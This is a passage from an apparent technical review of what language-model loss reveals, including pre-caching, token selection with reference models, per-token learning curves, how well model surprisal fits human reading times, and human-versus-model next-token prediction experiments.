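Wu and colleagues distinguished two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In the pre-caching explanation, the model computes information for later predictions even though it doesn't help the current one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To separate the two explanations, they used myopic training, which blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier hidden states, so training no longer rewards pre-caching.

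The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads random numbers and usually only has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it must add up the sines of the previous ten. A two-layer model does this well only if it computes each sine when the number arrives. Ordinary training produced models that did this even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, so that each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. At that 1% rate, the ordinary model's normalized error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

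The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, trained on passages of 64 tokens, reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05 nats under ordinary training, and the myopic model got about 94% of that benefit. The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started those runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the switch to myopic training.

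Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with losses of 3.29 nats for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. Their method probably explains some of the difference. They report also stopping later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention, which Wu and colleagues had left trainable. This makes it harder for the model to learn to use earlier text at all, so the 0.76-nat gap reflects more than preparation.

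They also split the gradient for any feature, meaning a direction in the hidden states that tracks some property of the text, into three parts: a direct part from the next prediction, a pre-cached part from later predictions, and a shared part that doesn't pass through the feature at that position. The shared part exists because all positions use the same weights, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it isn't. In the story models, parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from the hidden states with and without myopic training, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. But a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was came to depend on the pre-cached part during training.

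Rofin and colleagues also tested Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They deleted features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of this comparison. The features with the largest relative effect on later predictions were less useful than others for guessing tokens up to five places ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for that kind of look-ahead, though the evidence is a correlation in one fairly small model.

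Other experiments have looked for planning by changing a model's internal states and observing the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually continued correctly with "an", and it had internal features for "accountant" before it produced the article. Switching those features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where the model had failed made it more likely. The smallest models always chose "a". Knowing the profession lowers the loss on the article itself, so that loss can train a model to identify the profession in advance, without a gradient from later tokens.

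Plans over longer distances seem to be rarer. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. Replacing that state with one from a different couplet made Gemma produce that couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. In ordinary text, classifiers predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that planning distance also depends on the task, with short horizons in text generated from a grammar and longer ones in path-finding problems.

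Breaking down the loss by word class shows where predictions fail, but only indirectly which computations training improves. The small loss on a comma is weak evidence of how much the model computes at that comma for later use.

### Using a reference model

Nobody can read the entropy at one position directly from a text, but comparing models can cancel it out. If models A and B predict the same large group of tokens, both average losses contain the same entropy, so

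$$\mathcal L_A-\mathcal L_B=\text{excess}_A-\text{excess}_B$$

B's excess can't be negative, so A's excess is at least as large as the difference between their losses. If A has a loss of 3.0 nats on some group and B has 2.6, A's loss could still fall by at least 0.4 nats. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 2.6 nats is entropy.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, built a training method on this kind of difference and called the resulting models Rho-1. They first continued the training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and followed the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens:

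| Loss during the further training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens improved markedly. TinyLlama had already been trained extensively, so the first row largely reflects what it had learned earlier. The researchers thought the tokens in the last row were probably inherently unpredictable.

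They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. For each token in the training text, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the current loss of the model being trained. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model only on the 60% of tokens with the largest differences. The other tokens remained as context but didn't count toward the loss. Average accuracy on nine sets of mathematical and scientific questions was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For a seven-billion-parameter model, selection raised the average from 55.8% to 66.2%. With a general reference model and 80 billion tokens of mixed text, the average gain over 15 benchmarks was 6.8 points.

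Most of the gain from using the selected text probably came from steering the model toward similar text, much of which resembled the benchmark questions, rather than from removing noise. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on the mathematical web pages themselves, without the selected text, and used its losses and uncertainty to filter out noisy tokens. On the six benchmarks common to both experiments, the best version of this filter gained about 3 points over ordinary training, compared with about 23 for the reference model trained on selected text. The comparison isn't exact because the scoring rules also differed.

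A reference model therefore overestimates the noise in learnable text that it predicts badly. One trained on mathematics may have a high loss on a line of poetry, which will make the line look like noise. On average, the method underestimates the trained model's excess loss by exactly the reference model's own excess loss. Lin and colleagues' reference models started from the same base models as the models being trained, so they were stronger only on the kind of text they had been trained on further.

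Selecting single tokens by their excess loss can also bias the model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reference model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and the model in training gives it 0.4. The apparent excess is +0.58 bits when the coin lands heads and −0.58 when it lands tails. These differences average zero over many tosses, but a rule that keeps only the largest ones keeps the heads and drops the tails, so the model would learn that the coin favors heads.

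Later work has tried to do without the reference model. *ssToken* (2025) accepts the difference in losses as a measure of expected improvement but calls for more practical ways to select tokens. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, object that reference models require a lot of computation and may not generalize well. Their method trains on the tokens where the current model has the highest loss or is most uncertain. For models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, it reached the same loss with less computation. Although this rule keeps selecting inherently unpredictable tokens, it may save computation mainly by skipping easy ones. If so, the method would be unsuitable for estimating how much loss is learnable.

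### Following each token through training

Another option is to compare a model with its own later self. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* does this for individual held-out tokens in over 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The average loss falls along a smooth curve, but the loss on a single token typically stays high for a while, drops within a short period and then levels off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token:

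$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{after}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the middle of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size and $\lambda_i$ is its steepness. The drops had very similar shapes once aligned at their learning times. The smooth average curve therefore mostly reflects how many tokens the model learns at each stage, which is many early on and progressively fewer later. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training step.

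The size of the drop estimates how much of the loss was learnable, because training removed it. The paper's appendix compares learning times with other properties of the tokens. Rare tokens were learned substantially later than frequent ones. Tokens with longer dependencies were also learned later, where dependency length is the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. The average learning time kept rising past 256 tokens of context. Tokens in books, papers and general web pages were learned first, and those in reasoning texts and code last. These comparisons take one property at a time, so they don't show whether tokens with longer dependencies would still be learned later among equally frequent words.

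An intervention gives stronger evidence that learning times matter. The researchers estimated learning times with a 290-million-parameter model, then resumed training from step 2,000 with more passages whose tokens mostly had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. They had to choose whole passages because a model needs the preceding text to predict a token, so the result shows that the measure finds useful passages but doesn't isolate the effect of single tokens.

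A high, flat loss curve is harder to interpret. The paper calls tokens with such curves unlearned, and they might be pure noise, or they might need a larger model or longer training. The loss that remains after a drop is ambiguous in the same way, since a second drop could come after the end of the run.

A token's loss can also rise when the model improves. Suppose a model corrects its estimate of the fair coin's chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.5. The loss on a toss that landed heads falls by 0.74 bits, but the loss on one that landed tails rises by 0.49. Some of the tokens whose loss rose in Lin and colleagues' experiment may likewise be unlikely outcomes to which a better model correctly assigned a lower probability. The sigmoid fits also allow for rising losses, which the researchers describe as resembling forgetting. Averaging the loss over many similar contexts can separate forgetting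 from better calibration, which a single token's curve can't do.

### Comparing two models

If two trained models differ in only one respect, the tokens that one predicts better show what that difference made learnable. Hang, Yao and colleagues (*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, 2026) changed the size of the random starting weights. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, their small setting makes the typical starting weight about 45 times smaller than the standard one. With two adjustments to the architecture, small initialization lowered the loss and raised the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 22.5% to 25.0%.

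They then compared the two models' probabilities for the correct token over a validation set of four billion tokens. Most probabilities changed little or fell slightly, while a minority rose a lot. To see which tokens improved, the researchers ranked them by difficulty, measured as the average of the two models' losses, and divided them into ten equal groups. The gains were largest on moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller on the most difficult, which were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict. In a short derivation about a quadratic function, the tokens that improved were those that followed from earlier steps, such as the derivative and the critical point.

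This is roughly what we would expect if easy tokens have no excess loss left and the loss on the hardest is mostly entropy. Hang and colleagues conclude that small initialization mainly helps with context and reasoning. Their benchmarks only partly support this, because accuracy rose nearly as much on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall (4.2 points), as on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics (4.9 points).

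The comparison also tends to make the hardest group look unlearnable. If a story implies that Anna's coat is wet but the writer puts "dry", both models will probably have a high loss on that token, which places it in the hardest group. The model that follows the story better gives "dry" a lower probability, so it appears to have got worse. Ranking contexts by how uncertain the models are before they see the next token would avoid this problem.

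Hang and colleagues measure improvement by dividing the difference between the two probabilities by their average, which can never give more than 2. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 scores almost 2, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.6, though the first removes about 10 bits of loss and the second only 3.2. A plot of these scores can show where improvements are common, but calculating how much each group contributes to the fall in loss requires the losses themselves. Like any comparison between two models, this one also can't detect what both have failed to learn. The two models were the same size, so the comparison can't distinguish a word that only a much larger model could infer from one that is random.

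## Comparing model surprisal with human reading times

Reading times let us compare language models with people, rather than only with each other. If readers slow down at a word to which a large model assigns high probability, the model is probably using knowledge or memory that the readers lack. A model that assigns low probability to a word people read easily may have missed something they understand.

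### From reading times to a measure of fit

The method starts with a reading corpus, a set of texts with the time that each participant spent on each word. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, used four English ones that recur throughout this research:

| Corpus | Text | Words | Readers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 10 stories | 10,245 | 181 | Self-paced reading |
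| Dundee | 67 newspaper editorials | 51,501 | 10 | Eye tracking |
| GECO | An Agatha Christie novel | 56,441 | 14 | Eye tracking |
| Provo | 55 short passages | 2,746 | 84 | Eye tracking |

Researchers first remove unreliable data, such as words at the start or end of a sentence and key presses that came after less than a tenth of a second or more than three seconds. Then they run a language model over the same texts to get each word's surprisal.

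Next they fit a baseline regression, which predicts reading time as a weighted sum of properties other than surprisal. These usually include the word's length and position in the sentence, and often its frequency. Eye-tracking studies usually also include whether the reader looked at the previous word. Many regressions give each participant separate weights, because some people read faster than others. A second regression then adds surprisal. Some studies also include the properties of the previous word or two, because a difficult word can slow reading of the next one.

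The gain in fit is the improvement of the second regression over the first. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, compute it on words that they held out when fitting the regressions:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[\log f(y_t\mid x_t,s_t)-\log f(y_t\mid x_t)\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading time of word $t$, $x_t$ its baseline properties, $s_t$ its surprisal, and $f$ the probability density each regression assigns to the observed time. If surprisal doesn't help predict reading time, $\Delta$ is about zero or slightly negative.

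The size of the effect is the number of milliseconds that each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, and it can change without affecting the gain in fit. If a new model halved the surprisal of every word, the regression would double the milliseconds per bit and fit exactly as well as before. The fit gets worse only when a model changes the surprisal of some words relative to others.

Suppose readers spend an extra 4 milliseconds on a function word and an extra 48 on a name, and a small model assigns the words surprisals of 1 bit and 12 bits. A weight of 4 milliseconds per bit predicts both times exactly. Suppose a larger model also assigns the function word 1 bit, but assigns the name only 6. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the predicted time for the name is 24 milliseconds, half the actual time. At 8 milliseconds per bit, the prediction for the name is correct, but the prediction for the function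 word is 8 milliseconds instead of 4. Any weight in between predicts too little time for the name and too much for the function word.

### Milliseconds per bit

Wilcox and colleagues applied the method to eye-tracking data from readers of 11 languages in five language families. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language had read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. Adding surprisal from a multilingual model significantly improved the fit for gaze duration in every language. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time spent on the word and up to 2 milliseconds to the time spent on the next word. An earlier study of English had found 3.75 milliseconds per bit.

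These effects are small. Readers look at a word with a surprisal of 10 bits only 20 to 40 milliseconds longer than at a fully predictable one. The gain in fit was between 0.012 and 0.040 per word, which makes each observed time about 1% to 4% more probable on average. Surprisal reliably affects reading time but explains only a little of its variation.

Readers also seem to respond to uncertainty about the next word. Wilcox and colleagues added a predictor, the model's entropy at each position, which is the expected surprisal of the upcoming word. This significantly improved the fit for gaze duration in 5 of the 11 languages, though entropy was a poor substitute for surprisal. Readers may allow extra time in advance for words they expect to be difficult.

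A fixed number of milliseconds per bit makes sense only if reading time rises linearly with surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of probability. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. The main alternative was that readers prepare for likely words, saving time in proportion to each word's probability. Words with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 should then take about equally long to read, because readers would hardly prepare for either. On the logarithmic account, these words differ by 3.3 bits, so the difference in their reading times should be as large as that between words with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. A third possibility was that each additional bit adds more reading time when a word is already very surprising.

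Shain and colleagues took surprisals from five models, ranging from one based on counts of short word sequences to OpenAI's GPT-3. Across all models and datasets, surprisal predicted held-out reading times better than probability did, and better than any higher or lower power of surprisal they tried. A regression that could fit any curve did no better than a straight line. The exceptions were the self-paced data from Natural Stories and the two largest models, where a curve that steepens at high surprisal fit better. Wilcox and colleagues found no advantage for curves in any of their 11 languages.

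Reading time is a useful comparison for the loss because both grow linearly with the negative logarithm of a word's probability. If readers have their own probabilities for upcoming words, the time that surprisal adds over a passage is proportional to the total loss they would have as predictors of it. Any difference in how the two measures rank words therefore comes from a difference in what the model and the reader expect.

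The smallest version of GPT-2 fit Shain and colleagues' data better than the other models, including GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and is much better at predicting text. In the Provo corpus, GPT-2's surprisal even fit two of the eye-tracking measures better than cloze probabilities from human participants did. But a cloze task can't distinguish between low probabilities, and those differences matter a great deal on a logarithmic scale, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2's expectations are more human than people's own answers.

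### The reversal with scale

Until about 2021, studies consistently found that models with lower loss also fit reading times better. The finding that GPT-2 fits them better than GPT-3 is part of a reversal of that pattern. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler compared 17 models with up to 66 billion parameters from three families, OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT. In every family, on both Natural Stories and Dundee, the smallest model fit the reading times best and each larger one fit them worse.

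Oh and Schuler then separated the effect of model size from that of training in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023). They used Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order and saved at many points during training. Most of these models fit the reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, size made no systematic difference to the fit. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the fit worse.

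A model can also be too weak to fit reading times well. Oh and Schuler trained more models, with 6 to 70 million parameters, for 10,000 steps, and one with about 20 million fit best. When they plotted fit against how well the models predicted text, models of all sizes lay on a single curve that rises and then falls. Fit therefore seems to depend on how well a model predicts text, regardless of how it reached that level.

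Two billion tokens is more text than a person hears in a lifetime. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about 11 million words a year, which would add up to less than a billion even over a long life. The peak's exact location is uncertain because these regressions had no separate predictor for word frequency, and adding one could move it. Most of the evidence is from English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, points out that if the link between surprisal and effort depends on genre, the effect of scale should vary from corpus to corpus.

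To find out which words cause the reversal, Oh and Schuler looked for groups of words on which the regression's errors grew fastest with model size. Names were among the top two groups for all three families on both corpora. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, whereas people take longer to read a name like "Elvis Presley" than a common noun phrase like "a singer". The errors also grew notably on other nouns and on adjectives. On all these words, the regression underestimated human reading times, by more for larger models.

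On some function words, such as the modal verb "could", the predicted times were instead too long. This error also grew with model size, although the smallest and largest models' surprisals for modal verbs differed by less than 1 bit. The cause is the compromise in the example of the name and the function word. Larger models give lower surprisals overall, so the regression raises the milliseconds per bit and predicts times that are too long for words whose surprisal has hardly changed.

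### Word frequency as an explanation

Names, nouns and adjectives tend to be less common than function words, so word frequency might account for the whole pattern. Oh, Yue and Schuler tested this on all four corpora with 25 models (the 17 from the earlier comparison and the eight Pythia models). Their baseline included each word's frequency in about 33 billion tokens of text. They divided the reading data into five equal groups by word frequency and measured the regression's errors in each group.

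On all four corpora, the errors were largest for the rarest fifth of words, and grew fastest there as the models got better at predicting text. These words also had the largest difference in average surprisal between small and large models. As with names, the errors on rare words came mostly from predicting reading times that were too short. In the more common groups, the growth in error came mostly from predictions that were too long.

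They then tracked the Pythia models' surprisal in the five word-frequency groups at nine points in training. Before training, the rarest fifth had the highest surprisal because the tokenizer splits many rare words into several tokens. During the first 256 steps, the models mainly learned to predict common words, which left the rarer groups with a larger share of the remaining loss. After that, the surprisal of rarer words fell steadily too. Models of all sizes had similar surprisal until step 1,000. From step 2,000 onward, the larger models had lower surprisal than the smaller ones, and by the end of training this gap was wider for rarer groups.

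The errors on reading times followed the same schedule. Learning to predict rare words reduced these errors until step 1,000 and then increased them, more steeply in larger models. When a model has just begun to learn about rare words, its surprisal on them is too high to match human reading times, and with further learning it eventually becomes too low.

Oh, Yue and Schuler also asked what larger models use to predict rare words. They took the rarest fifth of words and limited the fully trained Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisal rose with each cut, and it rose more in the larger models, which had evidently benefited more from distant text. With only nine tokens, the larger models still predicted rare words better, so they must also have learned stronger associations between nearby words.

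The researchers describe these associations as superhumanly complex, but the truncation test can't identify what they consist of. When a model predicts a rare noun from nine tokens, it might be using a stored set phrase, a stored fact, or an inference about what the sentence requires, and any of these would lower the noun's surprisal in the same way.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that models fit reading times best when their predictions resemble those based on counts of short word sequences, though it notes that the cause of the later decline in fit is still not fully understood. This agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that such simple statistics explain most of a model's predictions early in training and less of them later. If this is right, large models may fit reading times less well partly because they use more of the text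 than people do when reading quickly, and a poor fit would not mean that a model understands the text poorly.

### Did the models see the test passages?

A simpler explanation is that large models had memorized the reading corpora, most of which draw on texts available online. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) searched for passages from five such corpora in Pythia's training data and in a public replica of GPT-2's. Only passages from Provo, which are very short, appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times. No shared sequence longer than 100 tokens appeared more than twice.

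The researchers then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 21 billion tokens of text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit the reading times worse on all five corpora. When they trained the same models on the test passages for a few steps, the reversal became stronger. Leakage can therefore exaggerate the reversal but isn't needed to produce it.

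The new models were small, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. The experiment also tested only one kind of memory. A model can also learn the name of a scientist in a passage, or a stock phrase the writer used, from thousands of other documents.

### Memory for facts and for earlier text

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. Many readers don't know how to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", so "Tupelo" surprises them, while a model that has learned the fact assigns it a high probability. A typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion. Models also forget less than people do, and can sometimes memorize a text after only a few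 exposures.

Transformers have a better short-term memory of the text so far than people do. A transformer can look up any earlier word in its context, so when a passage repeats, it can predict the repeated words with probabilities close to one. People predict the same words less accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Several studies have found that restricting a model's access to earlier words improves its fit to reading times.

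Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember. One study they cite, which comes closer to a test, found that training models on some biology and physics textbooks improved the fit to readers with expertise in those subjects, but training on too much made it worse. Oh and Linzen propose timing people as they read sentences about real people and places, and using a questionnaire to find out which facts the readers knew. If memory for facts causes the mismatch, a large model's surprisal should fit reading times better for readers who knew a fact than for those who didn't.

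Oh and Linzen also suspect that the training objective contributes. The next-token loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a model that expected "Memphis" and met "Tupelo" gets no credit for predicting a city in the right region. Human expectations seem to spread more widely over words with related meanings. They suggest training with a loss that rewards predictions close in meaning to the actual word, which might make a model's expectations more like a reader's.

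Recalling a birthplace and copying a name from fifty pages back each lower the ordinary loss by as many bits as an inference that makes a word equally predictable. When a word is much more predictable to a large model than to readers, some of the loss on that word was clearly learnable, but the cause may well be recall rather than reasoning. The mismatch with readers is therefore poor evidence that larger models reason better.

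### Gains on each word and gains in total

Oh, Yue and Schuler found that larger models differ most from smaller ones on rare words. In their vocabulary study, Chung and Kim concluded that frequent words dominate the loss. They also found that enlarging a model with a fixed vocabulary helps mainly on frequent words. These findings are compatible because how much a group of words adds to the total gain depends on how often the words occur as well as on how much each occurrence improves. If words that make up 2% of a text improve by 2 bits per occurrence, the average loss falls by 0.04 bits. If words that make up 75% of the text improve by only 0.2 bits per occurrence, it falls by 0.15 bits.

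This arithmetic only partly reconciles the two studies. Oh, Yue and Schuler's five groups are equal in size, so the group that gains most per occurrence also gains most in total. The results also differ because Chung and Kim's frequent words are a far larger group, covering about three quarters of all text.

The four equal groups of web-text tokens discussed earlier show how both findings can be true. The larger model improved most on the rarest quarter, which accounted for about 43% of the total gain. Its average improvement per token on the other three quarters was less than half as large, but they contained three times as many tokens and so accounted for the remaining 57%.

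That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why Chung and Kim found almost no improvement on the rarest words. These words may be too rare for either model to learn, and they would make up only a small part of Oh, Yue and Schuler's rarest fifth. If so, the gain per occurrence peaks somewhere between the rarest and the most common words, but we can't tell where from the published numbers. Comparing two models on one text, in narrow frequency bands and with every occurrence counted equally, would answer the question.

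### Is surprisal theory testable?

All this research relies on the idea that a word's difficulty follows its surprisal under some language model. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this claim, taken by itself, can't be wrong. Write $d(u\mid c)$ for the difficulty of word $u$ in context $c$. The theory then holds that

$$d(u\mid c)=-a\log q(u\mid c)+b(c)$$

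for some language model $q$, a positive constant $a$ and a baseline $b(c)$ that may depend on the context. But for any pattern of difficulty at all, one can define a language model by

$$q_d(u\mid c)=\frac{e^{-d(u\mid c)}}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_{u'}e^{-d(u'\mid c)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log q_d(u\mid c)=d(u\mid c)+\log Z(c)$, so the theory's equation holds exactly, with $a=1$ and $b(c)=-\log Z(c)$. The proof needs only a mild condition, such as a limit on how hard it can be to reach the end of a text.

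After "in the winter it is", hypothetical readers might have a difficulty of 3 with "cold", 2 with "dark" and 1 with "purple". If no other word can follow, the recipe produces a model that gives these words probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Their surprisals are 2.41, 1.41 and 0.41 nats, each 0.59 less than the word's difficulty. Surprisal theory can therefore accommodate these unrealistic readers as easily as real ones.

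Cotterell thinks researchers avoided the problem for two decades by tacitly assuming that the right $q$ is the distribution that produced the text. That assumption made the theory testable, because it predicts that better models of text will be better models of readers. The reversal with scale contradicts that prediction, and Cotterell concludes that the theory now needs a model of the reader that isn't derived from reading times.

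The case against the old assumption isn't conclusive. Cotterell acknowledges that it requires the largest models to be close to the true distribution of text, and that a model of conversation might be a better target than a model of web pages. Cotterell also cites a study finding that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well, so the decline may be specific to their final predictions. That wouldn't save the assumption, however, because only the final predictions approximate the text.

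The proof also doesn't invalidate the individual measurements. Wilcox and colleagues trained their single-language models on Wikipedia, without any reading times, and their regressions estimated a small number of weights instead of a free baseline for every context. So surprisal could have failed to predict reading times in any of the 11 languages. Cotterell does identify a milder circularity in practice, since researchers compare many models on reading data and later studies adopt the ones that perform best.

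Another possible defense is that readers do try to match the statistics of text but have limited memory and attention. Cotterell accepts this if researchers specify the limits independently, since otherwise they could explain any failure by inventing a limit to suit it. One group has partly met this condition by deriving a model of what readers forget from a fixed memory budget. Three experiments supported the model's predictions about deeply nested sentences, but it took its word probabilities from GPT-2, so only the memory part had an independent basis.

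A defender could also compare surprisal theory to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, which is equally untestable until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell replies that physicists fix their force laws in advance and use them to predict new facts, as when irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune. Some recent psycholinguistic work starts from the data instead. One team trained language models directly on reading times for garden-path sentences until the models' surprisals reproduced those times. The trained models still failed to reproduce some other known effects of memory on reading, so real networks are less flexible than the proof allows.

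Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to treating surprisals from different models as interchangeable, since the models compute them in different ways. They compared the models' probabilities with human answers to about 3,000 cloze sentences. Pythia's probabilities correlated at 0.43 with people's answers and at 0.92 with the probabilities from a GPT-2 model of similar size. By this measure, two similar models differ much less from each other than from people, though some of the difference from people arises because there were few human answers for unlikely words.

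We can measure the loss against reading times even if surprisal theory is incomplete, as long as independent evidence supports the explanation of each mismatch. If we treat every word to which a large model assigns too low a surprisal as a sign of superhuman memory, no result could contradict the memory account. Oh and Linzen's proposed questionnaire would avoid this circularity for facts, because it would establish what readers know without using their reading times.

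## Checking whether average surprisal tracks understanding

If predicting text better always meant understanding it better, people should have a lower loss than a small language model that can barely write a coherent page. Reading times can't test this, because they show where readers slow down but not the probability they would have given each word. Researchers have therefore asked people to predict text themselves. They have also studied words and problems that take people a lot of effort, to see whether models also do worse on them.

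### Shannon's guessing game

In Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, a person read part of a passage and guessed the next character until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. An identical twin who made the same guesses in the same order could reconstruct the passage from these numbers, so they contain all the information in the text.

Counting how many guesses a player needs for each character gives only a range for the entropy, because different probabilities can produce the same counts. Suppose the right character is the player's first guess half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third a quarter of the time. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% at every position, the entropy is 1.5 bits per character. But if a quarter of the characters are certain and the rest are an even choice among three, the counts are the same and the entropy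 is only 1.19 bits.

Shannon estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and Chan, 2022) converts this to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, assuming 4.5 characters per token. A perplexity of 7 is the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits for people is near the bottom of Shannon's range. The two eight-billion-parameter models in the tokenizer comparison had losses of about 0.75 bits per byte, though on different text. If 0.7 bits marked a human level of understanding, these fairly small models would almost have reached it.

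The players in Shannon's guessing game were his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, who guessed text from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In a comment on the 2022 post, Matthew Barnett objected that Shannon was estimating the entropy of English, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, not of a person. The researchers replied that Shannon had used people in place of the perfect predictor, so his figures describe people too.

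Even so, the method overstates how well the players predicted. They only had to guess characters in a good order, and Shannon then calculated the probabilities from how often each guess was right. Someone who ranks characters well but misjudges their probabilities would do well in this game and badly under the next-token loss. Cover and King later had people bet on the next character, so that misjudging the probabilities cost them money, and got a higher estimate than Shannon's.

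### People against small models

The post described experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The figures here are from the revised, peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). Sixty people read pages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, and guessed the most likely next token at each step. After each guess, the website showed them the correct token. Across 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

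Some of the gap came from tokenization, because few people know how a tokenizer splits words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the data, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this reduction was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate more accurately than people do.

Accuracy doesn't take account of confidence, so the researchers also estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two tokens. If $h(x)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the token that actually came next, then

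$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

because the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only "tea", "coffee" and "water" can come next, and the actual word is "tea". A person who thinks coffee is as likely as tea, and water half as likely, has ratios of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the probability of "tea" is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

The full sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, so the researchers estimated it from a sample. They drew the alternative tokens from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, and divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 gave that alternative, to correct for likely tokens coming up more often. Fifty-four participants saw the start of a text and two candidates, the real next token and one from GPT-2. They rated how likely one candidate was to be the real token, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%. To pool the 1,640 answers, the researchers had to assume that everyone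 would assign the same probabilities.

Players knew that one candidate came from a model, which gave them an extra clue. If both tokens seemed plausible but one looked typical of GPT-2, the other was more likely to be real. The researchers weighted the scores so that the best strategy was to ignore this clue and report the plain ratio, although some players found the scoring hard to understand.

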